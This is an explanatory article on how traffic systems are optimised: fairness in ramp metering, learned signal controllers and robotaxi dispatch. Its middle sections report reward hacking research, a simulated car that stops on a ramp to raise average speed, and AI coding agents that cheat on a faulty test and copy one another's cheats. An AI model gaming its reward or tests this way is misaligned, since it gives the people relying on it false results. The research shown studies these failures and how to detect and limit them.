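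Long waits also affect safety. The *Highway Capacity Manual* warns that pedestrians become impatient after about 30 seconds and are then likely to cross against the signal, whereas most will comply if they expect to wait less than ten seconds. With the long cycle in this example, the average wait is well over 30 seconds. When people give up and cross on red, the recorded average wait falls, so a city that measured only pedestrian delay could mistake dangerous crossings for better service. It would also need to count crossings against the signal.

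Engineers can also make green the default for pedestrians rather than making them request it. At some crossings in London, the pedestrian signal stays green until a vehicle approaches.

### What an hour is worth

A measure that counts everyone can still value some people's time more than others'. Before a government builds a road or railway, its economists usually multiply the hours it would save by a price per hour. They can base that price on what people are willing to pay, which they estimate from surveys or from choices such as whether to use a toll lane. Richer people can generally pay more to save an hour, so projects that serve them look more valuable.

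Suppose two projects cost the same. The first would save 1,000 hours a year for travellers willing to pay $40 an hour, and the second would save 2,000 hours for travellers willing to pay $15.

| Price of an hour | First project | Second project | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each group would pay | $40,000 | $30,000 | First |
| $20 for everyone | $20,000 | $40,000 | Second |

Some governments avoid the first result by using a standard value. Britain uses national averages for commuting and leisure trips, whatever the traveller's income, and the US government bases its value for personal travel on the national median household income. Work trips usually have a separate, higher value. The Minnesota evaluation also used a single value, which works out at about $9.85 an hour.

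Many economists object that a standard value can waste money. In the example, a government could build the first project, collect $35,000 from its users and give the money to the other group. The users would be $5,000 better off than with no project, and the other group would receive $5,000 more than the second project was worth to them. People on low incomes might also prefer cheaper fares to a faster journey that officials value at more than they would pay for it.

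This is a good argument when the payment happens. But the transport department that chooses the project usually has no power to tax one group and pay another, and the drivers queuing at Minnesota's ramps received no compensation. Without the transfer, willingness to pay just gives more weight to people with more money. A standard value is a reasonable second best in that case, although it can't fix an objective that leaves people out.

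Using one price for all delay can also obscure differences between kinds of delay. Cambridge Systematics priced unexpected delay the same as routine delay, but noted research suggesting the unexpected kind could be worth three times as much. Using that higher value would have added about $51 million a year to the meters' benefits, more than the whole published total.

### Three ways to add up the same waits

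Even if every minute has the same price, a designer has to decide how to combine a few long waits with many short ones. The simplest methods are to add them all up or to look only at the longest. There are also adjustable formulas that fall between the two. One family, alpha-fairness, comes from the study of how to share capacity on communication networks:

maximise the sum of u^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α)

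Here u is the benefit each user gets, and α sets how much extra weight the worst-off receive. At α = 0 the formula maximises the total, and as α grows it approaches maximising the smallest share. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms of u takes its place. Delay is a cost, so the equivalent for waiting times is:

minimise the sum of n × w^(1 + α)

where n is the number of people in a group and w is how long each of them waits. With α = 0 this is the total wait. With α = 1 the waits are squared, so an extra minute for someone already waiting 12 minutes counts five times as much as an extra minute for someone waiting two.

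Suppose a controller can run a freeway in three ways. Each affects 100 drivers already on the freeway, 20 at an outer ramp and 10 at an inner ramp. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Delay on the freeway | Delay at the outer ramp | Delay at the inner ramp | Total delay | Sum of squares | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes | **360** | 1,920 | 12 minutes |
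| Moderate | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 420 | **1,440** | 6 minutes |
| Loose | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 640 | 3,160 | **5 minutes** |

Each formula ranks a different plan first (in bold). The moderate plan scores better than the strict one once α passes about 0.5, and remains the best until α reaches nearly 13. Only an extreme concern for the longest delay justifies the loose plan, which makes 120 people wait two minutes longer so that ten can wait two minutes less.

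A limit on waiting is easier to explain to the public than a value of α, but it can be clumsy. A six-minute limit would select the moderate plan here. A four-minute limit would rule out all three plans, and the designer would have to decide what the controller should do when it cannot meet the limit.

Zhang and Levinson, in *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, applied the adjustable approach to freeways. They describe minimising total travel time as the most efficient but least equitable objective. Their alternative gives travel time different weights, which under certain assumptions means that each minute on a ramp counts for more as the wait grows. The published version presents a family of control strategies that give different degrees of priority to equity, because an efficient strategy may be politically unattractive.

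The efficiency lost by sharing delay more fairly depends on the road and the controller. *Efficiency and Equity Performance of a Coordinated Ramp Metering Algorithm* (Li, Ranjitkar and Zhao) reports a simulation in which the proposed method shared delay much more evenly with little loss of efficiency. But *C-EQ-ALINEA* (Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues, 2026) notes that conventional metering still often produces very uneven delays. It says agencies have been slow to adopt fairer methods partly because these need central computers, detailed traffic models or large amounts of data. The paper instead adapts ALINEA, a widely used rule that adjusts each ramp according to how full the freeway is, so that agencies could add the new method to their existing systems.

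### When unequal delay is unjust

Equal delay isn't necessarily a good outcome. If everyone in the example waited 12 minutes, a measure of inequality such as the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all shares are the same, would give a perfect score. Ten people would be no better off and the other 120 much worse off.

The National Academies list several principles a planner might use instead, including equal shares, shares according to need and the greatest total welfare. They add that many scholars would prioritize making sure everyone has sufficient access to the places they need to reach. A cap on waiting fits that last idea best, because it allows some people to wait longer than others, provided nobody waits too long.

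The old ramp queues were hard to defend under most of these principles. Every car that passes a bottleneck uses the same amount of its capacity, wherever it joined the freeway. Drivers from nearby ramps caused no more congestion than drivers from the outer suburbs, but they had to wait because engineers could put signals on their ramps. Many of them also had no practical alternative route, and those making short trips gained little in return for the wait.

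A message in *Correspondence of Ted Volk*, held by Minnesota's legislative library, defends ramp metering. It argues that the state could not let drivers from Edina enter freely if that made trips longer for people in Richfield and other suburbs, and that all metering strategies aim at total welfare. Some drivers had to wait somewhere, and queues on the ramps at least kept the freeway moving.

Large total gains can justify some inequality, especially when nobody knows in advance who will benefit. The Minnesota consultants estimated that the meters prevented 1,041 crashes a year. No driver could tell which crash they had avoided, and most people would probably accept a wait of two or three minutes for a safer and more predictable road. That argument weakens when the same people wait 20 minutes every day, because they can easily tell that they wait more than their share.

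How the decision is made also matters. Drivers had no say in the old formula, and MnDOT changed it only after the legislature intervened. For the study, MnDOT set up citizen and technical committees and surveyed about 1,500 travellers. Those steps gave the people in the queue a chance to object before the state chose a new limit, though they didn't settle how long a fair wait is.

The conflict between fairness and efficiency may also be smaller than it first appears. MnDOT later tested a strategy that identified in real time which ramps were feeding each bottleneck, instead of relying on fixed zones. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that both the freeway and the ramps performed substantially better than they had under the 2002 system in the same months of the previous year. Some of the delay that the four-minute limit seemed to cause was therefore caused by the software that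 enforced it.

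## What learning systems do with a traffic measure

The old ramp-meter formula in Minneapolis and St Paul left out the drivers waiting on the ramps. A learning system can also neglect those drivers, even if its designers count every car, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the system's score. Pan and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated ramp by replacing one sensible measure of congestion with another.

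### The car that never merges

In the simulation, cars on a ramp try to join a much busier highway. The true goal was mainly a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. The researchers used the proxy to train neural networks of many sizes to drive the automated cars. With a small network, the automated car merged, and the cars on the highway slowed slightly to let it in. With a larger network, the car stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

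As with the ten cars described earlier, average speed can rise while the average journey gets longer. If the merge holds ten cars to 20 mph, and stopping the ramp car lets the other nine drive at 25 mph, the average speed rises to (9 × 25 + 1 × 0) ÷ 10 = 22.5 mph. Over a mile, the nine drivers save 36 seconds each, or 5.4 minutes in total, so stopping the tenth car adds more travel time than it saves if it delays that car by more than 5.4 minutes. Melbourne's late trains skipped stations in a similar trade-off, although in that case a person made the decision.

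The change from merging to stopping was abrupt. Above a certain network size, the proxy score jumped and the true score dropped. An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning.

Pan and colleagues tested four proxies in traffic, covering all three errors they define. For each one, they checked whether larger networks did worse on the true goal.

| Kind of error | Proxy | Did the true score fall? |
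|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Wrong concept | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |

They tested five more proxies in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Of all nine proxies, five lowered the true score, four of them suddenly. Three of the five harmful proxies were for traffic, but the researchers picked the proxies themselves, so these fractions do not measure how often real objectives fail.

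The count also depends on what the researchers varied. In the Atari game, with proxies that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training did harm but larger networks did not. In traffic, they kept the network's size fixed and let it choose its acceleration more finely. The proxy score stayed about the same, but the true score fell. A more capable controller can therefore make a flawed objective more harmful, whether the improvement comes from its size, its training or its precision.

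*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, as it is at the merge. In the second, the reward may be reasonable but the learner exploits a gap in its environment. Some of the Atari policies, for example, triggered a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it survived without shooting. The usual remedy is to change the reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second. A rule against stopping on the ramp would change the environment when the fault is in the reward, and the car might only learn to creep forward at walking pace.

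### Trying to detect it

A city often cannot observe the true score, so Pan and colleagues tested whether software could recognise a bad policy from its behaviour alone. They gave each detector a trusted policy, a fairly small network with acceptable results, and measured how differently other policies acted in the same situations. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which would be 50 per cent for guessing.

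For the merge with average speed as the proxy, two detectors based on the average difference in behaviour scored 53 and 55 per cent, and a third, based on the range of differences, scored 71 per cent. For the scope error, the first two each scored 75 per cent and the third scored 57. Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. The samples were small (the first task had 23 policies, seven of them bad), so the exact percentages mean little. But none of these detectors was reliable for every type of error, and a city would have to choose one before it knew which error it had made.

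### Why a reasonable proxy stops working

On an ordinary day, faster traffic means shorter commutes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. The definition starts with a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A measure is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true goal across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did.

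The first condition excludes measures that were never sensible. A controller set to maximise commute times would produce terrible results, but nobody would call that hacking. The second condition uses ordinary behaviour as a baseline, so a mediocre policy does not count as hacking if it beats that baseline.

At the merge, the base policy was a network trained to imitate a standard model of human driving. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their behaviour provides almost no evidence about how to interpret average speed when one does. Training on the proxy produced a policy that left vehicles stopped on the ramp indefinitely.

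At the merge, Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between average speed and the true goal, while Pan and colleagues found a negative one, the only negative result among the cases they tested. Both can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments during human-like driving. When traffic is moving well, speed is high and people lose little time. Pan and colleagues took policies that were training on the proxy, ran each one 30 times, and compared whole runs. When the ramp car waits longer in a run, the highway is probably faster and the average commute longer, which would make the correlation negative.

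A city that checks a new measure against last year's traffic data is making the first kind of comparison. A strong correlation there is a reason to use the measure to describe traffic, but it gives little assurance about what a controller will do to maximise it. The second kind, which compares runs, is not a complete safeguard either, since the correlation between runs was positive in most of Pan and colleagues' cases of reward hacking.

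### Penalising unusual behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a remedy that follows from their definition. The policy still maximises the proxy, but loses points for getting into situations that are rare under the base policy:

score = proxy reward − λ × √(distance from the base policy)

λ = typical variation in the proxy reward × √(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal under the base policy. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. At r = 0.5 the last factor is 0.87, and at r = 0.9 it is 0.44.

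The distance is the chi-squared divergence, which compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action. Suppose there are only two situations, a car standing still on the ramp and everything else, and the first occurs 1 per cent of the time under human driving. If a new policy raises this to 2 per cent, the square root of the distance is about 0.1. If it raises it to 50 per cent, the square root is about 4.9. The penalty for parking on the ramp is therefore much larger than the penalty for a small departure from ordinary driving.

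Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty, with λ set by this formula, the true score must have improved too. They also prove that in some problems no policy can meet that condition, even though a better policy exists.

The table gives their results at the merge. The scores are negative because commute time counts as a penalty, so the score closest to zero is best.

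| Policy | True score, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, best penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained directly on the true goal | −0.93 |

With the best penalty, the policy achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement possible from training on the true goal. But the researchers chose that penalty using true scores, which a city may not have. With λ at a quarter of the best value, the policy still hacked its reward and scored −54.35. At five times the best value, the largest value the formula could give here, it scored −1.85, still better than the human drivers. An engineer who has to guess should therefore choose a strong penalty and accept a smaller improvement.

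Penalising only unusual actions, regardless of the situations they lead to, worked almost as well at the merge, with a score of −1.29, but did not improve on the base policy in the insulin and pandemic tests. A series of slightly unusual insulin doses can leave a patient with a very unusual blood sugar level, and a penalty on each dose separately will hardly reflect that.

A policy that stays close to ordinary behaviour also keeps that behaviour's faults. If the base policy imitated the old Minnesota ramp meters, a 20-minute wait would count as normal and the penalty would not shorten it.

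### What engineers reward at traffic signals

Most research on learned traffic control concerns signals rather than cars. Every few seconds, the controller decides whether to keep the current green light or change it, and then receives a reward. The usual goal is a short travel time, but that also depends on things the signal does not control, such as the road's free-flow speed. In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) explain that researchers had therefore been combining queue length, waiting time, delay and other measures into a weighted sum. There was no principled way to choose the weights, and small changes in them could produce very different results.

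Zheng and colleagues used queue length alone. They showed that, in a simplified junction, minimising it also minimises average travel time:

average travel time = (duration × average queue) ÷ number of vehicles + driving time without delay

If 120 vehicles pass in 600 seconds and the queue averages eight vehicles, each vehicle waits 600 × 8 ÷ 120 = 40 seconds on average. This calculation assumes that every vehicle is either standing in the queue or driving at free-flow speed, and that counting continues until the last vehicle has passed. It also gives future queues the same weight as present ones, whereas learning systems normally discount the future slightly.

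In a simulated junction with steady traffic, average travel time was 32 seconds when the controller's reward was queue length and 106 seconds when it was delay. The poor result for delay is surprising because delay is so close in meaning to travel time. The most likely explanation is that the controller found delay harder to learn from. An engineer choosing a reward therefore has to consider how well a system can learn from it as well as how closely it matches the goal.

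In another test, using traffic data from four junctions in Los Angeles, an earlier learned controller whose reward had several parts averaged 1,630 seconds per vehicle. Fixed signal timings averaged 683 seconds, and the queue-length controller averaged 127. The two learned controllers also received different information about the traffic, so their rewards explain only part of the gap between them.

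The proof covers only the average, so a controller can keep the queue short by leaving the same few drivers at a red light.

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 papers on learning systems that control several junctions. The most common reward was queue length alone, which twelve papers used, and five more combined it with waiting time. Only two of the 44 included pedestrians.

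| Reward | What the controller tries to do | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | Keep few vehicles standing | How long any one vehicle has stood |
| Delay | Reduce time lost to the signal | Who loses the time |
| Pressure | Even out traffic density before and after the junction | A few cars waiting on a quiet street |
| Throughput | Get many vehicles through | Anyone on an approach with little traffic |
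| Delay with a side-street penalty | Reduce delay while keeping side-street queues below a limit | A long wait in a short queue |

Pressure is the difference in traffic density between the lanes entering a junction and those leaving it. A controller that uses pressure gains little by sending cars into a road that is already full. Simply counting the queue would not prevent the controller from doing this.

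Some rewards measure the change in a quantity instead of its current level, which can weaken the penalty for long waits. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) rewards the controller for reducing, between one decision and the next, the total time that vehicles now at a junction have spent waiting. A car that waits for 60 seconds adds 60 to the total and removes 60 when it drives away, while a car that waits for five seconds adds and removes five. If the controller valued future rewards as much as present ones, both waits would have a net reward of zero. Long waits are penalized more only because the controller discounts the future, so the reward for finally letting the car go is worth less than the earlier losses. This gives the design good reason to include its further terms for fairness and for coordination between junctions.

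### The drivers with few cars behind them

Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2024), in *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles*, trained a controller to reduce average delay at one simulated junction. They subtracted a large number from the reward if a side-street queue exceeded a limit, and another if the controller ended a green light while a long queue was still using it. The penalties mostly helped the controller learn faster and did not change the final policy much.

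In moderate traffic, drivers turning left from the main street waited longer than with conventional signals that respond to detected vehicles. In training, 1,440 vehicles an hour went straight on and 171 turned left, so saving one second for each vehicle going straight on reduces total delay even if each left-turning driver waits up to 8.4 seconds longer. The penalty covered queues on side streets, so it did not apply to these drivers.

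The researchers trained a second controller to take over whenever a bus approached, with the bus's delay as its reward. It cut bus travel time by about 21 per cent but slightly increased delay on the side streets. Even with the right reward, a controller can learn from the wrong traffic. Most earlier studies used a single controller for all traffic and simulated far more buses than normal, up to 60 an hour in one case, to give it enough examples to learn from. Kwesiga and colleagues warn that such a controller may hold up other traffic unnecessarily on a street with a bus every fifteen minutes.

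Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, included fairness in the reward from the start. They simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs where robot vehicles regulate the traffic by deciding whether to stop or go, with human drivers following behind. The reward for each robot vehicle has three parts:

reward = benefit to its own queue − 0.2 × variance of all the queues − 0.5 × risk of conflict

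The variance is zero when all the queues are the same length and grows as they become less equal. To measure neglect, the researchers recorded the longest time that the average wait on any approach stayed above 60 seconds. With an earlier learned system that had no fairness term, that time was between 270 and 437 seconds, depending on the share of robot vehicles. With their own system and 90 per cent robot vehicles, it was 139.5 seconds, and average waits were also shorter.

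This suggests that a fairer controller need not be slower, though the systems compared also handled safety differently. Conventional signals did worst, with at least one approach neglected for the entire measurement period, which suggests that they were poorly timed and so easy to beat. Equal queues also do not guarantee equal waits. If one car is waiting on each approach, the variance in queue length is zero even if one of the cars has been there for five minutes.

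*FairSCOSCA* (2026) notes that researchers have used several definitions of fairness at signals. Some are based on the spread of waiting times, and others on delay as a share of the journey. Suppose two drivers each wait one minute, one on a five-minute trip and the other on a twenty-minute trip. Their delays are equal under the first definition, but under the second, the delay on the shorter trip is four times as large. A controller designed for one definition can look unfair by the other.

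### Rewards that include people on foot

The form of the penalty can matter as much as who is included. *DeCoR* (2026) tested three rewards for signals that serve both vehicles and pedestrians. The basic reward multiplies the longest current wait by the total queue length, and the others use penalties that rise linearly or exponentially. The table shows the reduction in waiting compared with the basic reward.

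| | Linear penalty | Exponential penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Total wait, vehicles | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| Total wait, pedestrians | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Longest wait, vehicles | 21.6% | 31.8% |
| Longest wait, pedestrians | 1.0% | 17.8% |

All three rewards counted pedestrians, but with the linear penalty nearly all the improvement went to vehicles. The exponential penalty was better for both groups on both measures. Giving extra weight to long waits did not lengthen the total wait for either group here, unlike in the freeway examples, where efficiency and equity conflicted. The basic reward may have been poor, which would leave room for both groups to gain.

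*Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a learned controller cut waits by up to 67 per cent for pedestrians and 39 per cent for vehicles, compared with fixed timings. It also changed the lights more than five times as often, although the reward did not include how often they changed. Frequent changes help pedestrians because they shorten the cycle, but the result also shows that a controller can learn behaviour nobody specified. The frequent changes were probably harmless here, but a designer would want to know about them before installing the system beside a school or a fire station.

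Zhang and colleagues base their controller's reward on the number of delayed people, including pedestrians, public transport passengers and people in cars. In seven simulated scenarios in Melbourne, the controller delayed fewer people than the alternatives. This reward gives a full tram much more weight than a car, whereas vehicle delay weights them equally. But each count treats a ten-second wait the same as a ten-minute one, so the weight of a long wait depends on how often the controller repeats the count.

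### Objectives that leave something out

Adding pedestrians to the measure still leaves out noise, danger, the comfort of the pavement and much else. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell study such omissions in general in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They imagine a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps optimising any such objective will eventually leave the person worse off than at the start, with no limit to how much worse.

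Suppose a signal divides 60 seconds between vehicles and pedestrians. Each group gains one point whenever its share doubles and loses one whenever its share halves. The city cares about the sum of both groups' points, but the controller counts only the vehicles' points. The table starts from a split that favours pedestrians.

| Vehicles' share | Pedestrians' share | Vehicles' points | Pedestrians' points | Total |
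|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 45 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| 45 seconds | 15 seconds | +1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 52.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds | +1.8 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| 59 seconds | 1 second | +2.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 |

The controller helps at first, which is probably when it would be evaluated in a trial. Vehicles can gain at most two points, because there are only 60 seconds to divide, but pedestrians lose another point each time their share of that time halves.

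The theorem needs four conditions, and this example meets them all:

- Resources are limited, so that more of one thing eventually means less of another.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. (The mathematical term is compactness.)
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough to outweigh every gain.
- The machine keeps going until it reaches the highest score it can get, or approaches it.

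A real junction may not meet the third condition. If the signal must give pedestrians at least seven seconds, their loss is limited. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. Pedestrians would therefore get exactly seven seconds. A minimum prevents the disaster, but it also becomes the normal level of service for anyone the objective leaves out, so the designers have to set it at a level they would accept every day.

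The proof does not show that every incomplete objective does harm in practice. A controller with limited powers may stop long before the total turns negative. An omitted feature may also improve along with the ones in the objective. For example, smoother traffic may be quieter.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave unchanged every feature omitted from its objective. It can then only do good, but it would have to know what those features are. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including what matters most at that point. This guarantees improvement as long as the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In their model, if the machine may be wasteful, the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. People must also remain able to change the objective,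 which in a city means keeping a record of what the reward was and who altered it.

### Cheating that spreads

The experiments at the merge involve a single policy with a bad objective. When many learning systems work together, one system's shortcut might also spread to the others. The clearest recent evidence comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by themselves. Each agent had to write code that several tests would check. One test was faulty and only forbidden code could pass it, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

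When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 per cent of those who saw it cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer in one experiment rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw them cheated anyway, presumably because the rejected code still showed them how.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating after three more rounds from 30 to 12 per cent. The models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every agent in the networks followed the rule on the next problem, so the habit of cheating did not always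 last.

Traffic controllers are unlikely to copy one another in this way. They mostly exchange vehicle counts and signal states, which contain no instructions for cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But learned traffic systems often use one policy for many vehicles. Islam and Li, for example, trained a single policy and gave it to every robot vehicle in the simulation. If such a policy contains a harmful shortcut, every vehicle that uses it has the shortcut from the start.

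Vaid's results are more relevant to how an operator tests these systems. The same model behaved well when it ran alone but badly when it ran with other agents, so a test at one junction may not predict behaviour across a hundred junctions. A system that has rejected a bad solution may also still have it in its records, where other agents can find it.

### The limits of small simulations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, many of them small. In one of Pan and colleagues' road networks, a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one, the policy controls one to four cars among 10 to 20 driven by humans. With so few vehicles, a single stopped car has a large effect on any average. In a city with thousands of cars, the same behaviour on one ramp might hardly change the total, so it would be less damaging overall but also harder to notice.

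The length of a simulation can determine how bad a result looks. The stopped car's journey time keeps growing until the simulation ends, so the score of −57.38 at the merge would have been worse in a longer run. That score is good evidence that the policy failed, but its ratio to the score for human driving, about 25 to 1, has no meaning for a real road. Islam and Li measured neglect over 500 seconds, so no approach could score worse than 500, even if its drivers would have waited longer.

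Traffic also changes in ways that training data may not cover. Zheng and colleagues trained a controller on one day's traffic and tested it on the next. It worked well until about seven in the evening, when the volume changed abruptly, and then it caused a jam. A version that continued to learn during the second day avoided the jam. But a controller that continues to learn also continues to change its policy to raise its score, so the results of an inspection may not apply to the policy it is running months later.

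Simulated drivers follow the car in front and keep to the rules they were given, so none of them turns round, takes another road, moves house or runs a red light after waiting too long, as real drivers might. Some of these responses would limit the harm, since a driver who can leave the ramp loses less time than one who cannot. Others would move the harm to streets outside the simulation. The simulation also leaves out political responses, such as when drivers in Minnesota persuaded the legislature to have the ramp meters switched off.

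## What robotaxi fleets and automated signals are optimised for today

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had at least 3,800 cars in US cities by September 2026, according to fleet figures reproduced in The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). Waymo publishes detailed crash data and reports many other results to regulators, but not the objective its dispatch software is optimised for. Outsiders have to infer that from where the cars go and the company's stated goals.

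### What operators have to report

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where robotaxis may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates them as a passenger service. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists what companies must submit, including miles driven, passengers carried, the distance to each pickup, the time between trips and requests for wheelchair-accessible cars. Larger operators must also report "stoppage events", when a car is stationary but should be moving. The list does not require companies to explain how their software weighs riders' waiting time against miles driven without passengers.

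Much of the detail is also secret. Waymo claims confidentiality for parts of its reports, and the CPUC says those claims are still under review for reports going back to 2022. City agencies have little power to demand more. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, complained to the CPUC that state reporting rules "leave large gaps" in what regulators and the public understand. The county's transport authority noted that the state had not adopted its earlier recommendations on transparency and performance standards (SFCTA, 2025).

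Other groups produce simpler figures from the public part of the data. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* calculates that Waymo fulfilled 95.5 per cent of 3.9 million requests in the last quarter of 2025. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* multiplies passengers by distance, so three people on a five-mile ride count as 15 passenger-miles.

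| Figure | Publisher | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger-miles | Our World in Data | Miles with nobody on board |
| Share of requests fulfilled | Robotaxi Tracker | How long riders waited |
| Miles at each stage of a trip | CPUC | Where and when cars drove empty |
| Time between trips | CPUC | Whether the car parked or kept moving |
| Stoppage events | CPUC, partly redacted | How many people each one held up |
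| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Near misses, blocked roads and total distance |

### How dispatch works

When someone requests a ride, the dispatcher assigns a car, which drives to the pickup, carries the passenger and becomes free again. The dispatcher then decides whether the car should wait nearby, go to a car park or move towards where the next passenger is likely to be.

Sending a rider the nearest car can increase the total wait. If Ana and Ben request rides at the same moment, one car might be two minutes from Ana and three from Ben, and another four minutes from Ana and nine from Ben. If Ana gets the nearer car, she waits two minutes and Ben waits nine, for a total of 11. If the dispatcher swaps the cars, Ana waits four minutes and Ben three, for a total of seven. Ana waits two minutes longer so that Ben can wait six minutes less. Route guidance makes the same trade when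 it sends a few drivers on a longer route.

At this stage, short waits and few empty miles go together, because the time a rider waits is the time the car spends driving to them empty. They come apart once a car has nobody to collect. A dispatcher can shorten future waits by moving idle cars towards expected demand, but if the demand doesn't appear, the car has made the trip for nothing. One way to combine the two is:

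cost = (price of a minute × minutes riders wait) + (price of a mile × empty miles)

Suppose a car drops someone off in a suburb six miles, or 18 minutes, from the city centre. If it moves to the centre now, it drives six empty miles. If it stays, it drives those miles only if somebody in the centre requests it, but that person then waits 18 minutes. If waiting costs 30 cents a minute and driving costs 50 cents a mile, moving is cheaper when the chance of a request is above 36 per cent. Adding a dollar a mile for the delay an empty car causes other road users raises that threshold to 63 per cent. When the chance is between 36 and 63 per cent, the company would send the car, but the city would prefer it to stay.

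A company can also shorten waits by buying more cars, so that one is usually close by. But *Relocating shared automated vehicles under parking constraints* found in a simulation of Amsterdam that a fleet large enough for the rush hour has many idle cars the rest of the day. These cars have to park or keep driving. In another simulation, Yan et al. kept average waits below five minutes with cars that each served up to 30 person-trips a day, but this involved 13 per cent more driving. Restricting parking added 8 per cent to the fleet's mileage. Letting strangers share rides cut mileage by 17 per cent, though sharing usually means a detour for at least one passenger.

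### Miles without a passenger

The best evidence on how much real robotaxis drive empty comes from Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, which analyses Waymo's reports to the CPUC from August 2023 to December 2025. Over nearly 14 million trips, the cars drove 86 million miles, only about 54 per cent of them with a passenger on board. For the rest, they were driving to pickups, repositioning or cruising between requests.

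The share of miles driven with a passenger was 36 per cent in the first month. It rose as the service grew, then levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025. Empty driving per trip fell from 5.1 miles to about 2.8, and the average time between passengers fell to about 18 minutes. Most of the improvement came from shorter drives to pickups, probably because a larger fleet was spread more evenly. The share of miles driven before a car had a request showed no clear trend.

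Ordinary ride-hailing is about as wasteful, with an empty share above 40 per cent in earlier research cited by Abdelhalim. The comparison is rough, because it compares one company in one state with estimates from other places and years, but nothing in it suggests that central control has yet solved the problem of empty driving. In Smith (2026), published in *Why, Robot*, Abdelhalim offers the explanation that robotaxis have to spread out from depots, whereas human drivers start from homes scattered across the city.

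The share of empty miles can also fall even when fleets drive just as many empty miles. If a car drives 2.8 empty miles per trip, 47 per cent of its miles are empty when the ride is 3.2 miles long, and 40 per cent when the ride is 4.2 miles long. Waymo's rides got longer in late 2025, as it expanded into suburbs and onto freeways. A city that judged the fleet by its share of empty miles could therefore reward it for attracting longer car journeys.

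Waymo argues that its interests match the city's. In Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), Arielle Fleisher, a policy manager at the company, accepts that roughly 40 per cent of its miles are empty but points out that Waymo pays for them, whereas Uber and Lyft leave that cost to their drivers. She is right that this gives Waymo a reason to cut empty miles. It would not make the company cut them as far as a city might want, because Waymo pays for electricity and tyres but not for the time other people lose behind its cars.

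### A place to wait

An idle robotaxi that parks adds nothing to traffic. Researchers at UC Irvine, UC Berkeley and Ajou University simulated the effects of banning robotaxis in San Francisco from waiting at the kerb between rides. Their model had 1,700 cars serving 68,000 trips a day, or 40 per car. That rate is close to Waymo's in the Bay Area, where about 1,200 cars provide 1.4 million rides a month.

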